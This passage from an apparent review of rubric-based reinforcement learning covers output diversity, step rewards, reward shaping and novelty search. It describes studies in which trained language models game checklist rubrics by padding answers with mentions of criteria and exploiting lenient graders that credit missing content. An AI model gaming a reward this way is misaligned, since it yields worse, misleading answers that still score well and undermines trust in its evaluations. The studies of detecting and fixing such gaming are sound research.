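Large samples can reveal repetition that nobody would notice in a few answers. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected about 1.1 million English poems from 16 models trained to follow instructions. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write a prompt for each combination, so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing.

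Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other patterns were specific to particular models. The smallest Gemma 3 model used "plea" in 53% of its poems, while models from other families used it in no more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Some models added titles without being asked, and seven of the ten most common titles began with "The Weight of", as did the titles of the two gladiator stories.

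Even the model with the fewest rhymes produced 9,817 different rhyming pairs, so these habits weren't due to a small vocabulary. But that model used most of its pairs rarely. The most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all uses, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems.

The comparison with human poems is approximate. The human poems had all been published and covered a different mix of forms and topics. A larger collection also tends to contain more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and can account for a bigger share of the uses. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge the differences in size and balance and treat the human poems as a rough reference.

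Some researchers conclude that models are "lazy", meaning that they can write varied poems but usually don't. This fits the theory that training with a KL penalty can make an answer very rare but not impossible.

The poems can't show what caused the repetition, because the study didn't include the same models before instruction training or compare different kinds of reward. Some of the habits might come from the original training text, from examples the models learned to imitate, or from reinforcement learning of any kind. Repeated words also don't prove that the poems had the same ideas, since two poems can both mention light and have little else in common.

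### How much of the narrowing comes from rubrics?

Models' outputs became less varied in *REI*, which used a learned verifier, and in Song and colleagues' work, which used verifiable rewards, so narrowing under rubric training isn't necessarily due to the rubric. The effect also isn't always large. GX-Chen and colleagues found hardly any narrowing with a preference-trained reward model.

Researchers who measured diversity under rubric training were mainly testing a new method against plain rubric training, so they had more reason to tune the new method than the baseline. Rankings can change when another team runs the comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that their method, RuscaRL, scored higher than plain rubric training, but when Hou and colleagues used RuscaRL as a baseline, it scored lower on average. The two teams weren't fully independent, since researchers from the Chinese carmaker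 Li Auto worked on both papers.

RuscaRL and plain rubric training both use a rubric as the reward, but RuscaRL also gives the policy hints. Even a fair comparison of the two could show only whether hints help preserve diversity, not how much diversity a rubric with different criteria would have preserved.

None of the papers discussed here reports an experiment that changes only the number of criteria, or only how specific they are, and then measures diversity. Several ran similar experiments but measured only quality. Mei and colleagues varied the length and specificity of their rubrics, and Goel and colleagues compared specific criteria with general guidelines. Hou and colleagues varied how many criteria they gave as hints, from one to all those the policy had missed, and found that five gave the best writing scores.

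Those teams could get a preliminary result with little compute by sampling more answers from models they have already trained. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one policy on the same clinic prompts with the same grader. One copy would be trained with five criteria that leave the method open, another with ten such criteria, and a third with five, one or two of which are replaced by prescriptive ones. Experts would then identify the good plans from each copy and from the starting model, and count the different approaches in each set.

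The copies would have to be compared at similar quality as well as after the same number of steps. A longer rubric produces fewer tied scores, so it may move the policy further over those steps. Without the quality match, ten criteria could appear to narrow the answers more than five only because the policy had learned faster.

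## Rewarding the steps on the way to an answer

Rubric rewards usually apply to a finished answer, but developers can also reward the steps that led to it. Rewarding steps gives the policy more detailed feedback. It can also favor a familiar route over a better one, because anyone who writes criteria for a step needs some idea of where the work should go.

### Why a final score may not be enough

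Suppose the policy now prepares the clinic's plan in stages. It reads the records of missed appointments, checks the bus timetable, estimates the cost of several remedies and then drafts a plan. A score of 0.8 for the plan doesn't show whether checking the timetable helped or whether the cost estimate was wrong. GRPO encourages or discourages all these steps equally.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward based only on the final answer would reinforce wrong steps or discourage right ones. They had a language model judge every step in about 1,000 solutions that a small Qwen model had written to mathematics problems. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. These errors in the reward partly cancel out over many attempts, but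 each attempt at a long task takes a lot of computation.

A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many rhombuses make up a telescopic door. One solution correctly calculated 20, wrongly halved it to 10, added 1 to get 11, and then stated that the correct number was 20. A reward based only on the final answer would score this solution the same as a sound one, although the same reasoning would probably fail on the next problem.

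### Attaching criteria to steps

Xie and colleagues' method, SRaR, ties each criterion to a step. GPT-5 writes several solutions to a problem. It then compares those that reached the right answer with those that didn't, and writes a short list of criteria. Most describe steps a solution should contain, some describe mistakes, and a few add a bonus for an especially clever approach. During training, a grader decides whether a solution meets each criterion and which step that judgment applies to. Each step's advantage is the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer plus an adjustment for that step alone.

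With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when each solution got a single score from the same kind of rubric. On one hard competition, the share of solutions that got stuck in repetitive self-correction fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. Step-level feedback helped here even though the grader and human annotators agreed only 80.7% of the time on which step a criterion concerned.

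However, the criteria favor known methods. GPT-5 is instructed to use key steps from "the standard solution path". One training problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. Three criteria require the solution to multiply the two equations, expand the product and isolate the answer, which is 10. Someone could instead solve for y, use the first equation to get xy = 3y − 1, and also arrive at 10. That solution would get credit for its answer but none from these three criteria. It would also miss the bonus, which goes to solutions that multiply the equations without solving for x or y.

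SRaR also compares steps by their number, so it compares the second step of one solution with the second steps of the others in its group. This makes sense when all the solutions follow a similar order, but a solution that uses another method may do something quite different in its second step. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may reflect GPT-5's preferred ways of reasoning, particularly when other valid strategies rarely appear among the solutions GPT-5 writes.

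When Xie and colleagues trained with only the criteria that describe mistakes, the average was 72.0%, almost as good as with the full list. A list of mistakes usually leaves more routes open than a list of required steps. Gunjal and colleagues' pitfall criteria hadn't helped, but GPT-5 had the advantage of studying actual failed solutions. Xie and colleagues didn't measure diversity, so it's unknown whether the mistake-only version preserved a wider range of approaches.

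Criteria can also come from steps that successful attempts have in common. In *AutoRubric*, a model attempts each problem eight times. If at least four attempts reach the right answer, a language model compares the correct ones and turns their shared steps into a list of checkpoints, with an average of 3.5 per list. The reward combines the correctness of the answer with the share of checkpoints that the solution passes. Although the criteria describe individual steps, the policy gets one number for the whole solution.

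Adding the checkpoints made the reasoning more reliable. Jia and colleagues measured strict accuracy, which counts a right answer only if the reasoning leads to it. Strict accuracy rose from 47.1% to 53.2%, while ordinary accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 55.3%. So most of the benefit came from removing solutions like the one about the telescopic door.

But the method discards steps that appear in only a few successful attempts, because such steps are often spurious or unnecessary. A rare step can also belong to a good method that the model seldom uses. If five successful clinic plans began with a patient survey and one began by comparing missed visits with the bus timetable, only the survey would become a checkpoint. If the answer and the checkpoints have equal weight, a correct solution that takes an unlisted route could score 0.5, the same as a wrong solution that passes every checkpoint.

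Developers can prevent that tie by rewarding steps only in attempts that succeed. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions that require a model to follow a chain of eight links through very long collections of documents. The criteria were the names of the entities along the chain, such as people and places. A wrong answer got a reward of 0, however many names it mentioned. A right answer got 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many names it mentioned compared with the best attempt in its group.

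With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave an average of 59.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 53.7 when only the final answer counted. When wrong answers could also earn credit for names, the average was 57.1. The total reward ended up higher in that version because failed attempts earned partial credit, even though the policy answered fewer training questions correctly and mentioned fewer of the right names. Lin and colleagues conclude that giving credit to wrong answers pushed the policy toward listing likely names from the documents.

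The restriction guarantees that a success scores higher than a failure, but training can still discourage unusual successes. If every plan in a group succeeds but half of them take an unlisted route and score lower, GRPO discourages that half as strongly as if they had failed. This matters less in *LongTraceRL*, where a language model wrote each question around one chain and was told to leave no shortcuts. A clinic plan has neither such a chain nor a single correct answer, so developers would first have to decide what counts as success.

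*DRACO* (2026) trains agents using a grader that cites the steps that justify each verdict, and it uses these citations to distribute credit within an attempt. A step's credit can't have the opposite sign to the whole attempt's advantage. This prevents a bad plan from being reinforced because of a few impressive steps, but it also means that training can't reinforce a promising new step in an attempt that scored below average.

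### A milestone that rewards the wrong plan

Rewarding even a sensible milestone can reverse the ranking of two successful plans. Suppose developers give the policy 0.3 for choosing a way to contact patients before their appointments, to help it make progress on the clinic plan. One attempt reaches this milestone and ends with a reminder plan worth 0.6, for a total of 0.9. Another skips the milestone and ends with a transport plan worth 0.8, so the better plan earns less reward.

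A bonus smaller than 0.2 would have left the transport plan ahead. But developers rarely know in advance how much better an unlisted route might be, and a bonus small enough to be safe may be too small to help.

The reversal can have a large effect on training. With equal starting odds and a KL penalty strength of 0.05, the formula for the best possible policy gives odds without the bonus of 55 to 1 in favor of transport, and odds with the bonus of 7.4 to 1 in favor of reminders.

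*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus can distort preferences in this way even if the policy can earn it only once. Repeated bonuses are worse because they can reward a longer attempt or a delayed finish more than a good result.

### Paying back the bonus

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns a number called a potential to each state of the task. For the clinic plan, a state consists of everything the policy has read, done and written so far. Whenever the policy moves from one state to another, it gets an extra reward of

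F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, and Φ is the potential. The discount γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full.

Suppose the potential is 0.3 at the milestone and 0 everywhere else. The policy still earns 0.3 when it reaches the milestone, but it loses that 0.3 when it moves on, because the potential falls back to 0.

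| Plan | Reaching the milestone | Moving on | Value of the finished plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transport | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The transport plan wins again. The same thing happens with any number of milestones. When γ is 1, the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

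The potential of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a study of robot control, works through the same cancellation with a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, reaching the clinic milestone earns 0.27. The 0.3 deducted one step later is discounted to 0.27, so the two amounts cancel.

For this to work, the potential has to be 0 when the attempt ends, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. If the potential were still 0.3 when the reminder plan was finished, the plan would keep the bonus and win 0.9 to 0.8. As long as the potential ends at 0, one that measures progress poorly may slow learning, but it won't change the best policy. This is true even if the potential changes during training.

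Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward that doesn't have this form may make a worse policy look best. (Rescaling all the rewards is also harmless.) An ordinary milestone bonus can still be harmless, and one of 0.1 would have left the clinic's plans in the right order. But its form doesn't guarantee this, so developers need to know something about the task.

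### Why step criteria lack this guarantee

Under ordinary step criteria, a solution that meets a criterion in its second step keeps the credit whatever happens later. Deducting the credit at a later step wouldn't fix this in SRaR, because its rubric adjustment for each step depends only on the criteria for that step. Training would still encourage the step that earned the credit, and would discourage the later step where it was deducted. Potential-based shaping assumes that the learner evaluates an action by all the rewards that follow, including the deduction.

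Proper shaping has no effect when GRPO gives each answer a single score. *TACO* (2026) shows that such shaping changes the total reward by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so their rewards all change by the same amount, and GRPO removes that change when it subtracts the group's average. A training method has to assign credit step by step to benefit from shaping.

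Researchers who apply the idea to language models usually treat it as inspiration. *TACO* uses the difference in potential as a signal for tool use, but it normalizes rewards within groups and only approximates the value of a state, so it presents the theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from the results of attempts that pass through the same state. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping only as a model of how steps should be credited, since the method doesn't have access to the true value of an unfinished proof. These methods may work well, but the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged.

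Even perfect shaping can change what a learner tries first. Some reinforcement learning methods keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner of this kind makes the same updates with shaping rewards as it would without them if its initial estimates were set according to the potential. In the clinic example, the learner would start out as if the milestone were worth an extra 0.3. It would tend to explore reminder plans first and correct its estimates as results came in.

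This initial preference does no lasting harm with unlimited experience, but language-model training often lasts only a few hundred steps. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so Wiewiora's result doesn't apply to it directly. Still, any step reward that makes reminder plans more common early in training could make transport plans too rare to sample before the policy learns that they are better.

### When apparent progress leads to a dead end

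Rewarding apparent progress can fail even when the measure of progress is accurate. Lehman and Stanley studied this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) using evolutionary search, in which a computer repeatedly selects programs and makes small random changes to them. In one task, the programs steered a simulated robot through a maze. Favoring the robots that finish closest to the exit can fail because a robot can be close to the exit but stuck behind a wall, while the real route may begin by leading away from the exit. The search then keeps improving robots that drive into the same dead end.

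Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the distance to the exit and favors robots that finish somewhere new. *NOVELEAT* gives the formula for the novelty score:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

Here x is a robot's behavior and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviors found so far. If behavior means the robot's final position, a robot that stops one meter from each of the three nearest earlier robots' final positions has a novelty of 1. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, six, seven and eight meters from the three nearest, has a novelty of 7, even if it is farther from the exit. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, another robot that stops there gets little reward.

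Novelty search did significantly better than search for the exit in the maze and in a second task, where programs learned to make a two-legged robot walk. Lehman and Stanley conclude that some problems are best solved by ignoring the objective. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue that the difficulty grows as objectives become more ambitious, because measures of progress then provide less information about how to reach them. This is a strong case against assuming that a step is worth rewarding because it looks closer to the goal.

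The case for rewarding novelty is weaker in open-ended writing than in a maze. A maze has a limited number of places, so a search for new ones has a reasonable chance of reaching the exit, but there are endless ways for a clinic plan to be new and useless. It is also easy to see when a robot has reached the exit, and distance in a maze is easier to measure than the difference between two clinic plans.

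*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows how an agent can keep finding novelty without learning anything. In its example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. When the agent starts the machine, it can inspect the alarm to find out whether it will ever ring, but the machine's display then goes dark for good. Or it can skip the inspection and keep a display that shows random digits and colors. For long enough runs, skipping the inspection is the best choice under either a bonus for rarely seen observations or a reward for observations that are hard to predict. The display keeps producing variety, but the agent already knows the rule that generates it.

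Viteri and colleagues also identify conditions under which such rewards lead to good exploration, but the example shows that new observations don't always provide useful information. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exploration bonuses also usually lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Researchers have found ways to convert some of them into a form that has it.

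### Rewarding research steps for being new

A step reward could credit a step for opening a new direction without specifying which direction. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the systematic testing of "day science". They trained two small Qwen models to write long-term research proposals from the titles of grants awarded by the US National Science Foundation. The models trained on 4,414 titles, mostly in computer science, engineering and mathematics, and never saw what the funded researchers had proposed.

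The policy could take up to five actions before finishing. It could search for papers, stage a debate between imaginary experts, challenge an assumption, or write. For every action except writing, it chose one of five levels of creativity, each described in words. A search at the lowest level used terms from the grant's title, while one at the highest level looked in distant fields. Challenging an assumption could mean questioning a detail of the proposal or a belief held by a whole field.

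The *outcome reward* depended only on the finished proposal. GPT-4.1 divided the proposal into ideas and scored them from 1 to 5 on three qualities: how far they departed from existing work, how relevant they were to the grant's topic, and how feasible their research plans were. The reward weighted the three qualities equally. It used the average scores for the first two but the lowest score for feasibility, because one impossible stage can ruin a project.

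In a second version, half the reward came from the steps. A grader scored each action for exploration (whether it opened a direction that earlier actions hadn't covered) and contribution (how much it improved the final proposal). Scores ran from −1 to 1, and each unused action counted as −1. The scoring rules didn't name a method or topic, but they did reward extra steps. If four actions are available, an attempt with two actions scoring 0.5 each gets a step reward of −0.25. Adding a third action that mostly repeats earlier work and contributes little, scoring −0.5, raises the step reward to −0.125.

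During training, the researchers also sometimes replaced the policy's chosen action and creativity level with a random alternative. The chance of replacement started at 50% and declined over time. They did this to expose the policy to unfamiliar moves that it could adopt later if they led to better proposals.

To test the models, Kargupta and colleagues compared each proposal with a reference that GPT-5.1 reconstructed from the real project's abstract, results and related papers. One model predicted which of the two would lead to more citations, and GPT-5.1 judged which was more original. The researchers also sorted the proposals into seven research approaches, such as relaxing an assumption or fixing a known failure, and seven kinds of contribution, such as a new tool or a new theory. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns measure variety as the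 number of equally common types that would produce it.

| Model | Preferred for predicted citations | Preferred for originality | Research approaches (of 7) | Kinds of contribution (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing directly | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 29.9% | 56.3% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 26.2% | 61.6% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The step reward made proposals somewhat more original, but it lowered their predicted impact and reduced the variety of the whole set. The loss of variety is the clearest difference, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two trained models overlap on originality and predicted citations but not on either measure of variety. Kargupta and colleagues therefore prefer the outcome reward as the default. The intervals don't account for differences between training runs, so repeating the experiment could give different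 results.

For a grant about improving online lectures, the model trained only on outcomes proposed turning a recorded lecture into a live session, with an AI agent that asks questions and gives hints. The model trained with the step reward proposed lectures containing deliberate errors for students to find. The second idea is arguably more original, but its proposal included performance figures that nobody could verify.

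The value of the step reward also depended on whether the agent could choose a creativity level. The researchers trained another agent without that choice but with otherwise the same actions. When it was trained on the outcome reward alone, judges preferred its proposals for originality in 46.6% of comparisons. Adding the step reward lowered this to 6.5%, no better than the agent before training.

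It's unclear how much the random interventions helped. According to the paper's discussion, removing them cut the number of research approaches from 6.6 to 5.9. But the results table lists the model without interventions as a version of the one with step rewards, which had 6.0 approaches. If the table is right, removing the interventions only cut the number from 6.0 to 5.9, so they made almost no difference to variety.

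The automated judges are another source of uncertainty. Two experienced researchers checked a small sample and agreed with the citation model 76.7% of the time and with GPT-5.1's originality verdicts 72.4% of the time. The measures of variety compare one proposal from each of many grants, so they don't show whether a model would give ten different proposals if asked ten times about the same grant.

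The study's results suggest that a step reward can favor unfamiliar ideas without requiring particular steps, but that this isn't enough to keep the search broad. This may be partly because the exploration score compares an action only with earlier actions in the same attempt. A policy could search a distant field and then challenge a major assumption in every attempt, and the grader could still rate each step as new. The policy trained with step rewards did develop a preference of this kind, challenging assumptions more often than the other models whose actions the researchers tracked. A score that compared each step with those in other attempts would give the policy more reason to vary its approach.

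## How models game a checklist, and how criteria are revised during training

A policy can often raise its rubric reward more easily by writing a longer answer than by writing a better one. Suppose the clinic's rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, such as "The plan covers transport", "The plan covers text reminders" and "The plan names someone responsible". A plan that works out one remedy carefully might meet five of them and get 0.5, while a plan with a sentence on every topic gets 1.0, even if the clinic couldn't carry out half of it.

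This also makes different answers more alike. Before training, the policy might have proposed transport in one plan and reminders in another. Afterward, both plans would include transport, reminders and everything else on the checklist.

### The answer that mentions everything

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics from *RubricHub*. One model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic checked the results. In a medical run with an accurate training grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance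 by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

This may be because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize undesirable content carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

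Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these results are correlational. They ran each setup only once and didn't test the explanation directly by training with a rebalanced rubric. Still, the imbalance is easy to understand, because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. Instructions for writing rubrics can make this worse. The ones in *Chasing the Tail* told GPT-4.1 to think of every element of a perfect response and give each its own criterion.

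### Credit for things an answer doesn't contain

The policy can also exploit a lenient grader. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The graders often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or gave credit for discussing the right topic without making the required point.

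The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write ten answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks while the policy is learning what the criteria require. In every run, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weaker graders, the training reward kept rising long after that point.

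*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether graders give credit for content that is missing from an answer. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers from training, deleting everything that met a given criterion and leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had marked as met, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. Some deletions may have left traces of the required content, but the graders clearly overlooked many of the omissions. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varied by region. The criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

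In response, Fan and Yoon changed both the grading and the rubrics. For each criterion, the grader gives separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often misses and rewrites ambiguous ones without changing what they require. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. Gains on the hard part of HealthBench were about 2.5 to 3.2 points.

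Retraining the starting model with only the final rubric recovered 5% of the HealthBench gain. Revising the criteria as the policy changes therefore seems to help, although each result comes from one training run.

The method makes criteria more precise but doesn't widen the range of answers they accept. In Fan and Yoon's example, "considers the patient's location" is changed to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording stops a vague answer from getting credit, but it would also exclude an answer that gave the checkup schedule for every region, which might help the patient just as much. The experiments measured the quality of answers, not their diversity.

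### Why medicine got worse and writing got better

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar decline to adding up credit for separate criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on the criteria written for each conversation, called *coverage*, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, called *appropriateness*, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician-agreed criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, were not used in training.

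One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the scores changed. Some edits mentioned a checklist item without analyzing it. For example, an edit might add "Consider text reminders" to a plan about buses. Other edits added correct, relevant material that no criterion required, such as a paragraph on what reminders would cost. The table compares the effects of these edits with the change in appropriateness after training, measured on 200 prompts in each domain.

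| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Reward for added substance | Reward for naming, as a share of the reward for substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +22.7 | 32% |
| Science | −11.2 | +10.8 | −8% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +17.9 | 13% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +18.9 | 7% |

In medicine, the policy could raise its reward both by mentioning items without substance and by adding substantive content that wasn't requested, and appropriateness fell furthest there. Science criteria often required a derivation, so mentions alone didn't raise the reward, but extra substance did. Deleting the key recommendation from a medical answer lowered its score by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test didn't lower it at all.

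These two routes help explain why medicine did so badly, but not why writing improved, since added material raised the reward for writing almost as much as the reward for medicine. The researchers leave the question open, but suggest that writing models may work extra material into a piece instead of tacking it on. Readers may also welcome detail in a story that would get in the way in urgent advice. Two judges that didn't use a rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time, so the improvement doesn't depend on judging by a rubric. The same two judges disagreed about science, where one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%.

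### Making criteria count together

ProRubric, the remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding what the patient should do next. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

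This makes easy additions less rewarding when the rest of the answer is poor. In the clinic's original rubric, including a way to check the result always adds 0.2 to a plan's reward. If all three criteria formed one group, the same addition would raise the expected reward by the probability that the plan meets the other two. The increase would be 0.1 for a policy that meets both 10% of the time, and 0.8 for one that meets both 80% of the time.

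| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate criteria, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In medicine, ProRubric recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness and also improved coverage. But a grader that read the unchanged list and gave one overall score did about as well, as did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. The main benefit therefore seems to come from not rewarding each criterion separately, which may help explain why overall scores also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. In science, ProRubric had a clearer advantage, recovering 7.5 points of appropriateness while simpler changes to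 the scoring recovered at most 3.2.

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness. A limit like the 750 words in Goel and colleagues' study of research plans can restrain padding, but the policy is still rewarded for filling the available space with easy items. ProRubric reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because credit still adds up across groups. Its medical answers were about 9,800 characters long, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and were still less appropriate.

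Grouping can also make a prescriptive criterion more harmful. Suppose the clinic's rubric again includes a text-reminder criterion with a weight of 5 out of 15. A transport plan that meets every other criterion scores 0.67. If the reminder criterion is grouped with the one for addressing a likely cause, the plan loses credit for both and scores 0.33. ProRubric's experiments didn't test whether such losses reduce diversity.

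### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a rubric's most damaging mistakes are about the best answers. They use the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1. After training, 63% of the policy's answers would come from the starting model's top-scoring tenth, and less than 1% from its bottom half. Misranking answers within the top tenth would therefore send the policy toward the wrong ones, while confusing a bad answer with a terrible one would hardly matter.

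Zhang and colleagues calculated that a reward that correctly ranked only the best 10% of answers could still produce a nearly optimal policy, provided that training moved the policy far enough from the starting model. This is a strong reason to make rubrics better at telling excellent answers apart, but a small model rarely writes excellent answers for a rubric writer to study. Before training, they therefore collected answers from stronger models and had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare the two that scored highest on the current rubric and revise the criteria to separate them.

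They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 prompts in each domain. The table shows the results for health, where the win rate is against Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
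| Refined with four pairs from a wider range of excellent models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, win rates began to collapse after about 60 steps with the original rubrics and after about 160 with those refined on the most varied answers. Refinement delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. The refined rubrics were still poor at separating strong answers. In 47.9% of cases, up from 40.3%, they picked the answer that a separate judge preferred, with ties counted as mistakes.

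Varied reference answers improved the policy, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy's own answers became more varied. The revisions give some cause for concern, because about 16.7% added a demand for explicit statements or justifications, while only 5.6% broadened criteria to accept several approaches. In one case, two answers about a seriously ill patient tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging. Mentioning imaging may well be essential in medicine, but similar additions to the clinic's rubric could favor one remedy.

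### Adding criteria as the policy changes

A rubric writer can't foresee everything a policy will do during training, so OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), adds criteria as training proceeds. It starts with a human-written rubric, compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference model, and turns the important differences into new criteria. If the policy started padding its clinic plans with irrelevant remedies, the comparison could produce a criterion that penalizes them. The method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone on three benchmarks of chat and science questions.

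OnlineRubrics can reward an unusual approach if the comparison reveals a strength that the original criteria missed. But those criteria still apply, and any criterion drawn from a comparison can turn an incidental difference into a requirement. The reported gains are in quality, so they don't show which effect is more common.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. The criteria change during training to include information the model has found and to distinguish between its current reports. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed earlier open models at writing such reports.

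In the clinic example, a search could turn up a study of telephone appointments and lead to a criterion that the original rubric writer would never have considered. The rubric can then reward more kinds of good plan, but the new criteria depend on what the policy searches for. If it searches only for studies of reminders, they will mostly concern reminders. *DR Tulu*'s main results are about the quality of reports, so they don't show whether the policy explores more widely.

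### Comparing answers with each other

Another option is to do without a fixed list. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a grader compare two answers, identify their main differences, and write weighted criteria for that pair alone. The grader scores each criterion from −2 to 2, where 0 means the answers are equally good. General principles guide its choice of criteria. The researchers improved these principles with an automated search that checked each version against about 2,000 human preferences.

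During training, the grader compares every answer in a group with one randomly chosen member. A group of eight therefore needs seven comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. Programs separately check requirements such as word limits.

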